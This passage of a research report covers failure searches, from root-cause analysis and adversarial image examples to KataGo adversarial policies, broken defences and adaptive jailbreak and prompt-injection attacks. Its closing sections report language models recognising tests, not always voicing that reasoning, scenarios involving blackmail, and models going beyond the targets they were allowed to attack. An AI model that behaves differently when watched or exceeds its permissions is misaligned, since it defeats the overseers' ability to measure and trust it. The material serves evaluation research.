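In their experiments with BugDoc, Lourenço and colleagues also took SMAC, an optimiser that normally searches for good parameter settings, and set it to search for bad ones. It returned complete failing runs without showing which parameters were responsible. They then gave its runs to two existing programs that look for explanations in recorded data. In most cases, those programs did better with runs chosen by BugDoc. A search for bad results tends to collect failures, but an engineer looking for the cause also needs successful runs that differ from the failures in only one or two respects.

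A region can predict failures accurately without this kind of evidence. In a test on database logs, where new runs were impossible, the root causes BugDoc reported predicted problems in held-back records with 98% accuracy. The region "hot and lot B" would also predict every failure in the chip records.

### Enough to cause failure, but not necessary

Lourenço and colleagues warn that their root causes are not "actual causes" in the sense used in theories of causality. The system always fails when a definitive root cause is present, but it may still fail in another way after that cause is removed.

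This can mislead a method that changes one condition at a time. Suppose that chips fail when they are hot at low voltage, and also when they are cool with a fast clock. The engineer starts with a failing chip that is hot, at low voltage, with a fast clock. Her successful chip is cool, at normal voltage, with a slow clock. She copies the conditions across one by one:

| Change | Temperature | Voltage | Clock | Result |
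|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hot | Low | Fast | Fails |
| Cool the chip | Cool | Low | Fast | Fails |
| Raise the voltage | Cool | Normal | Fast | Fails |
| Slow the clock | Cool | Normal | Slow | Passes |

She concludes that the fast clock caused the failure. But the first chip failed because it was hot and at low voltage, and would have failed with a slow clock too. Cooling it replaced one cause of failure with another. BugDoc reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with several successful runs and combining the results. It can guarantee the right answer only if those runs share no values with the failing run or with one another, which is impossible if a parameter has only two values.

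Delta debugging avoids the problem by assuming that if two sets of changes both cause the failure, the changes they share must also cause it. Under this assumption, which Tao and Xue call *unambiguity*, two separate causes cannot exist.

Asking what would have happened without a particular fault can also give the wrong answer. Suppose a cooling system needs two of its three pumps, and all three break. If any one of them had kept working, the system would still have failed, so by the simple definition no pump's failure was a cause. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) notes that this kind of test is often too weak for robust systems, where a failure takes several faults. Reliability engineers instead use *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of faults that stop the system. Here, any two broken pumps form such a set.

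Failures in tests of controllers for physical machines can also have several minimal explanations. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (2026) explains a failure by finding a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces it, and notes that different sets may each be enough. It also measures a fault's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the failure depended on that fault alone. In the example, one other pump would have to work, so each broken pump has a responsibility of 1/2.

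### Which part stopped behaving normally?

Researchers who study causal root cause analysis usually start with a system that normally works and ask which part changed. If a chip overheats because its fan has broken, a failure region may show only that the chip is hot, although the fan is the part that needs replacing.

Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Probability of Root Cause* that the field lacked a formal definition of a root cause. Some methods select the first cause in the chain, and others favour causes close to the failure. The paper defines a root cause by what would have happened in the individual case under different conditions, and gives a formula for the probability that a given set of variables is the root cause.

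Many of these methods use a *causal graph*, which has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines its value from the variables that affect it. A root cause is a variable whose mechanism changed. The fan's mechanism changed, but the chip's temperature still responded normally to the fan.

Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, look for the changed mechanism using only one abnormal record. They calculate how rare each value would be in normal operation. Their main result is that a mildly unusual value seldom causes a much rarer one. Suppose that supply voltage affects a chip's error rate. The voltage was as low as it is on one day in 10, and the error rate was as high as it is on one day in 10,000. If the error rate's own mechanism were working normally,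 a voltage this unusual would lead to such a rare error rate at most about once in 1,000 times, so it is hard to defend the claim that the mechanism was normal. If the voltage had been as low as it is on one day in 5,000, the limit would be one in two, and there would be little reason to look beyond the voltage.

One of their two methods uses the causal graph and picks the variable whose rarity increases most compared with the variables that affect it. The other lists the rarest values without using the graph. The guarantees require a single root cause, a graph in which at most one route connects any two variables, and a condition on the data that usually holds only approximately. In simulations where more than one route connected some pairs of variables, the graph method was among the best, while the list did less well. On real data from cloud services, the list often did well, but other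 methods beat both in some settings.

The requirement of a single root cause matters. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that when there are two root causes, something affected by the first may change more than the second does. An engineer who judges by the size of the change would then overlook the second root cause.

*Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions* (Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) sets two conditions for a root cause. The variable must be abnormal while the variables that affect it are normal, and giving it a normal value must remove the failure. The second condition is hard to check because failures are rare. A model trained on normal operation has little data on overheated chips, so its reconstruction of what happened in one may be badly wrong. The paper's method instead gives the suspected variable a normal value, draws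 the unmeasured influences on later variables from their usual range, and checks whether the predicted result is normal.

This method needs the causal graph and allows at most one root cause on any path to the failure. It was more accurate than earlier methods on simulated systems and on PetShop, a set of faults in a cloud application. But it resamples the unmeasured influences, which adds error when they vary a lot. In some simulations, reconstructing the event worked better.

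Weilbach, Gerwinn and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual-based Root Cause Analysis for Dynamical Systems*, extend the question to systems that change over time. They ask whether the failure would still have occurred if one subsystem had behaved normally at a particular moment. To answer this, they need records of normal operation, at least an outline of the causal graph, and a test for failure. They found more of the true root causes by both restoring a subsystem's normal rule of behaviour and removing outside disturbances than by removing disturbances alone.

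The methods in all three papers can identify a cause that a failure region alone does not reveal, but they need more information. They also cannot replace a reversed search during design. If the design is poor, every mechanism may work as intended while the chip still fails whenever it is hot and at low voltage, so there is no normal behaviour to restore.

### One root cause or several?

Many people who study accidents object to the idea of a root cause. Complex systems usually have several layers of protection, so an accident happens only when several things go wrong together, each necessary but not sufficient on its own. Which one gets called the root cause depends more on where the investigators stopped than on how the accident happened, and the label encourages them to repair one fault and leave the others.

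Orchard and colleagues reply that a single cause is only a working hypothesis. They accept that several mechanisms may have changed, but first try explanations with one change and add more if those fail. Weilbach and colleagues also consider one change at a time, partly to save computation and partly because two root causes are very unlikely to occur at exactly the same moment.

That is a sensible way to begin, but the argument from probability is weak for systems with backups. Suppose a system has two pumps but needs only one, and each breaks independently on one day in 1,000. Days with one broken pump are about 2,000 times as common as days with two. But the system stops only when both are broken, so every system failure has two causes.

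Some newer methods look for several causes from the start. *MATERO-RCA* (Tao, Huang and Xiao, 2026) uses an optimiser to find a set of faults whose repair would clear the alarms in an industrial plant. The optimisation also favours repaired records that are consistent with normal operation and penalises each added fault, which leads to simple explanations without assuming a single cause. Tao and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on simulated and real data, although their method also needs a causal graph.

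*Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2026) presents a method that needs no causal graph and allows feedback loops, but assumes that every effect is proportional to its cause. The method returns a short list that may include some variables that are not root causes. It can also miss a root cause if two faults cancel out. For example, if one fault raises a voltage by exactly as much as another lowers it, the voltage looks normal.

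The objection to single root causes applies less to failure regions, because a region such as "hot and low voltage" names two conditions without ranking them. An engineer can still make the mistake later by picking one condition and calling it the cause. Either a better heat sink or a higher voltage would stop these failures, and the choice between them may depend only on cost.

### Using diagnosed causes to guide an optimiser

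In *Fix Where It Fails*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured whether finding causes is worth the extra work for AI models that list the relationships in a picture, such as "man, riding, horse". They left the models unchanged and used AI agents to search for improvements to the surrounding software. In some searches, an agent first diagnosed why the model was missing relationships.

A model can miss a relationship between two objects at any of five stages: locating both objects, naming them, pairing them, choosing the right word for the relationship and ranking the result highly enough. Kim and colleagues replaced the output of each stage with the correct answer and measured how many relationships this recovered. The results depended on the order of the corrections. If the model has overlooked an object, recovering the relationship requires correcting both the location and the pairing,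 so whichever correction comes second gets all the credit. They therefore averaged the results over all 120 possible orders, which in this example attributes half of the error to each of the two stages.

The agent also had to test its explanations. Before each test, it wrote down how much it expected a change to help. It counted a cause as confirmed only if the improvement was at least half as large as predicted and unlikely to be due to the choice of pictures, and if the change also helped on a separate set of pictures.

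For two of the three models, the guided search matched what the other searches achieved in 12 rounds after five rounds for one and four for the other, so it was up to three times as fast. In the first stage of the searches, 60% of the proposed fixes reduced the error they targeted, compared with 41% when the researchers reassigned the targets at random. The diagnosis added little for the third model, which left out far more objects than the other two. That fault was obvious from its output, so the other searches found it too.

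Kim and colleagues ran each search only once, so luck may explain part of the difference in speed. Unlike most engineers, they also knew the correct output of every stage and could correct one stage without disturbing the rest. An engineer with a failing chip can raise its voltage or cool it, but can seldom replace a single transistor with a perfect one to see whether the failure goes away.

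## What have reversed searches shown about learned systems?

Neural networks are unusually easy to search for failures, because the calculation used to train them can also be used to find inputs that make them fail. Training changes a network's weights to lower its *loss*, a number that rises as its answers get worse. An adversarial search keeps the weights (the knobs, in this report's terms) fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

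### One step in each direction

Let J(w, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights w on an input x whose correct answer is y. A simple training step is

w ← w − η ∇w J(w, x, y)

and the adversarial step that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) is

x ← x + ε sign(∇x J(w, x, y))

∇w J is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, ∇x J is its slope with respect to each input value, and η sets the size of the training step. The second formula uses only the sign of each slope, so every input value moves up or down by ε and the new input stays in a box of radius ε around the old one.

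Suppose a classifier multiplies four pixels by the weights (2, −1, 3, −2) and adds the results. It labels the picture a 3 if the total is positive and a 7 if it is negative. A picture of a 3 has the pixels (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), so the total is 0.3 and the label is correct. A standard loss for a 3, ln(1 + e^−total), gives 0.554. A training step with learning rate η = 0.1 changes the weights to about (2.02, −0.98, 3.01, −1.97), which reduces the loss to 0.539.

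An adversarial step with ε = 0.05 keeps the original weights and changes the pixels to (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65). The total falls to −0.1, the loss rises to 0.744, and the classifier now outputs 7. Of the 16 ways to move the four pixels up or down by 0.05, only this one makes the total negative.

The adversarial step's advantage over random changes grows with the number of pixels. If a picture had 784 pixels and every weight were 1 or −1, randomly moving each pixel up or down by 0.05 would typically change the total by about 1.4, because most of the changes cancel out, while an adversarial step of the same size would change it by 39. On real pictures of handwritten 3s and 7s, Goodfellow and colleagues raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% by moving each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white.

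For a linear classifier, this one step finds the worst picture in the box. In a deeper network the slopes change along the way, so stronger searches take many small steps and return to the box whenever they leave it. These searches can still stop at a local peak, so finding no failure doesn't prove that none exists, whereas exact solvers can certify that a whole region is free of failures.

Putting the two directions together gives *adversarial training*, which chooses the weights to minimise

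the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in the box of J(w, x + δ, y) ].

SMLP's forward search has the same form, since it also picks the knob settings whose worst nearby response is best. Goodfellow and colleagues used a simple version of adversarial training to cut a digit classifier's error rate on adversarial pictures from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size added left the error rate at 86% or more.

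### Defences that had only survived weak searches

Researchers proposed many other defences and reported that adversarial searches seldom beat them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the slopes useless to the search.

For example, suppose the four-pixel classifier first rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel no longer affects the total, so every slope is 0 and the search has no direction to follow. It therefore finds no failures, although they still exist. Moving each pixel by 0.06 in the same directions as before gives (0.44, 0.46, 0.24, 0.66), which rounds to (0.4, 0.5, 0.2, 0.7). The total is then −0.5, compared with −0.18 without rounding, so the rounding, meant as a defence, has made the classifier worse.

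In one remedy, Athalye and colleagues run the classifier with the rounding but calculate the slopes as though it were absent. With this and related techniques, they completely broke six of the seven defences, leaving them with accuracies between 0 and 9%, and partly broke the seventh. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on useless slopes, kept an accuracy of 47%.

They also listed signs that a search is too weak. For example, random testing may find failures that the search missed, or a larger ε may not produce more failures. Another sign is that the search does not always make the classifier fail, even when it can change a picture without limit. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) showed that this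 was a mistake, because some defences hide their slopes without producing the signs.

By 2020, the inventors of nearly all new defences against adversarial examples had tested them with searches adapted to each defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen of the defences it examined, mostly with simpler searches than the inventors had used. Some of the original searches had maximised the wrong quantity. The input with the highest loss was not necessarily one that the classifier got wrong, so even a perfect optimiser would have failed.

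Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate such searches, since each defence needs its own. This has become less true. In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language-model agents the papers and code for 51 implementations of real defences, and the best agent succeeded 21% of the time. The models dated from early 2025 and are now well out of date. The paper also counts more than thirty published defences that later work has shown to be ineffective.

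### Reading a robustness figure

A classifier's *robust accuracy* is the share of test pictures that it classifies correctly even after the search has done its worst. The figure is therefore an upper limit, and a better search can only lower it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists the result of a standard set of searches next to the lowest figure that anyone has obtained. These are some of its entries from April 2026 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range per pixel:

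| Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy, standard searches | Robust accuracy, strongest known search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest-ranked model | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same model with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| Training for provable robustness | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |

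MeanSparse, an extra processing step, seemed to set a record with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. A search adapted to it lowered that figure to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same model without the step. RobustBench invites such searches and ranks models by their lowest figure. But the higher figure is still used, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model based on it.

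The figure in the last row is the most trustworthy, although the classifier is poor. Its makers proved that its robust accuracy is at least 32.24%, so no future search can find a lower figure, and the best search so far has reached 32.64%. For the three rows in the middle of the table, nobody knows how far the true figure is below the reported one.

Accuracy on adversarially altered pictures has risen from 44% for the first well-known adversarially trained model to nearly 74%. However, Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones and found that, where an ordinary model with exactly the same network design was available, the robust models were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, depending on the test.

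Large commercial models still fail on altered images that look normal to people. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, ran a standard search method, about a decade old, on publicly available image models, then showed the resulting images to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 and two others. Across hundreds of attempts to make a model mistake one person for another or miss unsuitable content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100%. Failures found on the public models often recurred in the commercial ones, probably because image models learn similar low-level features.

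### The Go program that lost to a bad player

Unlike a picture classifier, which gives one answer per picture, KataGo chooses hundreds of moves in a game. It is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo had learned by playing against itself, with both sides improving. Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and let only the adversary learn. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary first trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it started to win.

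The first adversary won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while a few of the adversary's stones still stood in KataGo's territory. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, but under the computer rules that KataGo trained with, KataGo lost the territory and the game because of them. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo did not look ahead. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

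A second search, run on the repaired program, produced an adversary that won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 *visits* (steps of look-ahead search before each move). At that setting, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

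The adversary plays badly and loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

The ring let researchers describe a whole class of failures, where one lost game would have given them only a counterexample. The best evidence for the class is that people could use the description to win. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a huge advantage. Others have since beaten several Go programs in the same way. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of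 nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

Finding the cause of KataGo's mistake was harder. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on positions with a ring of stones and on nearly identical positions without one. Activity differed sharply in a few channels of the 26th layer. This difference helps locate the mistake inside the network, but it doesn't explain why training produced it.

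### Repairs that did not last

KataGo's developer changed a small share of its training games to start from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer beat KataGo at 32 visits. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair on later versions and tried two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, a convolutional network, with a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each result. (KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.)

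| Repair | How the new adversary wins | Visits by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 version | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, adversary from the last round | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, adversary trained separately | Ring | 512 | 81% |
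| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs made attacks harder. For example, the adversary that had won 81% of its games won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits. Yet each repaired program still lost to rings that a human could handle as easily as the old ones. Training on a counterexample seems to remove only nearby failures, much as a counterexample in SMLP's solver excludes only the settings around it. Over the nine rounds, the attacks that found these failures also took 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

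The "gift" is a different kind of failure, which a search only for rings would have missed. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move.

The vision transformer tested whether convolution caused the weakness. A convolutional network processes the board in small patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it therefore learns a local rule for whether stones are safe, which fails on large groups. If so, a transformer should have been much less vulnerable, because it can compare distant points directly. It lost 78% of its games, which rules out convolution as the explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect training by self-play, because an opponent with the same weakness never exploits it, but they have not tested this by training a strong program in another way. A commenter on *Beyond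 the Board*, a post about the results, suggests instead that some of the newer attacks work by delaying the collapse until it is too many moves away for the network to detect.

The same thing has happened outside board games. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a search for weaknesses in a neural network that corrects errors in quantum computers. Retraining the network cut successful attacks on its weakest spot from 36,610 to 1,339, but a new search then found another weak spot.

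### Regions made of text

Text has no natural equivalent of the box of radius ε that defines "nearby" for images. Adding the word "not" can reverse a request, and two prompts with no words in common can mean the same thing. A failure region for a language model is therefore more like a subgroup in a table of records. It might be a topic, a writing style or a cluster of similar prompts, and it has a failure rate instead of a guarantee.

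Suppose a search finds one counterexample, in which a model invents a court ruling when a user asks in formal legal language about an obscure case from the 1850s. The developer could then write 100 prompts in everyday language about similar old cases, and 100 in formal language about recent, famous cases. If the model invents rulings for 38 of the first set and 2 of the second, the failure region is probably defined by topic, and style hardly matters.

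Most published searches stop once they find a counterexample. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in another. The behaviour could be an exact string of words or anything that fits a written description. The search succeeded more than 80% of the time for both kinds of target, but that rate does not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

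*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) stays closer to ordinary use, starting from harmless tasks in an existing benchmark for agents that operate a computer for someone. A language model first proposes changes to the instructions that might lead the agent to do harm nobody asked for. The agent then carries out the task, and the model revises the instructions based on what happened. The search succeeds only if the agent does harm and the instructions stay within set limits. Among searches over text, this comes nearest to looking for the failure closest to normal operation.

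Defences for language models are failing in the same way as the image defences. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites two studies that used searches adapted to the defence. One got past 12 defences, and the other got past all eight it tried. Some of these defences had looked robust against a fixed list of attacks.

How often a failure occurs in ordinary use depends on how common the region is and how often the model fails in it. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is about old court cases, and that the model invents a ruling in 5% of those. That makes one failure in 200,000 conversations. A random sample of a few thousand would almost certainly miss it, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would produce 50 such failures daily. If the developer instead tests 1,000 prompts on the topic, she should see about 50 failures, and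 can multiply that failure rate by the topic's share of real conversations, which is a simple use of importance weights. This works only if her prompts resemble what users write, and prompts from an adversarial search usually don't.

### When the judge is wrong

The result of a Go game needs no interpretation, and a program can check whether a classifier has labelled a picture correctly. Carlini and colleagues chose image defences for their benchmark partly because success can be checked automatically. Deciding whether a paragraph of text is unacceptable takes judgement, and a search may need thousands of these decisions, so researchers usually have another model make them.

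*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) uses the same judge to guide the search and to score the results. A language model writes a prompt, reads the response and the judge's verdict, and tries again, up to ten times. The search ends when the judge first reports a success. Using one judge keeps the scores comparable across the paper's experiments, but it provides no way to detect the judge's mistakes.

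Stopping at the first success makes small errors add up. Suppose the model under test never gives an unacceptable response, and the judge wrongly condemns 2% of acceptable ones. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

so the report would say that the search had defeated the model on nearly a fifth of the behaviours tested. With a 5% error rate the figure would be 40%. A search that learns from the verdicts could do worse still, because it may drift towards harmless responses that happen to confuse the judge. This is the same weakness as in a search of a fitted model, which also seeks out the places where the model is most wrong.

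A second judge with independent errors would confirm only 2% of the false alarms, leaving fewer than one in 200 behaviours wrongly counted as failures. But two judges built from similar models probably share many of their errors, so a person should read at least a sample of the reported failures. They should also read some of the reported passes, because if the judge misses a whole kind of failure, the search won't be steered towards it and it will be missing from the results.

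Developers can measure some biases directly. hugobowne's *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of whether Claude models score a conversation higher when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, showed a stronger bias. The result is reassuring about this one bias in the newer models, but they could still misjudge harm.

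### When the model recognises the test

A language model may notice that a situation looks like a test and respond differently, whereas a circuit board behaves the same on a test bench as in a product if the conditions are the same. OpenAI uses *metagaming* for the broader habit of reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task. Metagaming is not harmful in itself, but a model would have to do it to evade monitoring or training.

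Models' ability to recognise tests was already affecting results in 2025. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often understood that it was being tested. Anthropic left out the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests used many variants of three extreme scenarios in which a model might, for example, commit blackmail. The model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour in them to show what it would do in a similar real emergency (Willison, 2025, quoting Anthropic).

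Later models recognise tests too. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also reported significant rates of test recognition and reasoning about grades in Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and said the model did not always put them into words. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of test recognition in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it was set to reason at length.

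A good result can also be hard to interpret, as GPT-6 Astra shows. OpenAI tested whether a model given a very difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's announcement, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up was contrived and that in at least half of the runs Astra reasoned about how it would be graded.

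The objection weakens the result but doesn't refute it. If Astra's written reasoning showed every case in which it thought about grading, the remaining runs would be a fair test, and Astra made no attempt in those either. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5 does not always mention such thoughts, which suggests that a developer can't safely sort the runs this way. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

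A model's measured failure rate can be far too low if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose that a model fails 1% of the time when it believes the situation is real, never fails when it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of tests. Out of 1,000 tests, only 100 can expose a failure, and there is a 37% chance that they all pass. If they do, the rule of dividing 3 by the number of tests would put the failure rate below 0.3%, less than a third of the true value. Running more tests of the same kind would bring the measured rate closer to 0.1%, a tenth of the true value.

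Adversarial searches may make a model more likely to recognise that it is being tested, because they often produce prompts that no ordinary user would write. The model might then behave well because it has noticed the test, or misbehave because it thinks the scenario is a game. A model can also mistake a real system for a test and do things that it would otherwise avoid. After incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic became less certain about how its models behave, and raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".
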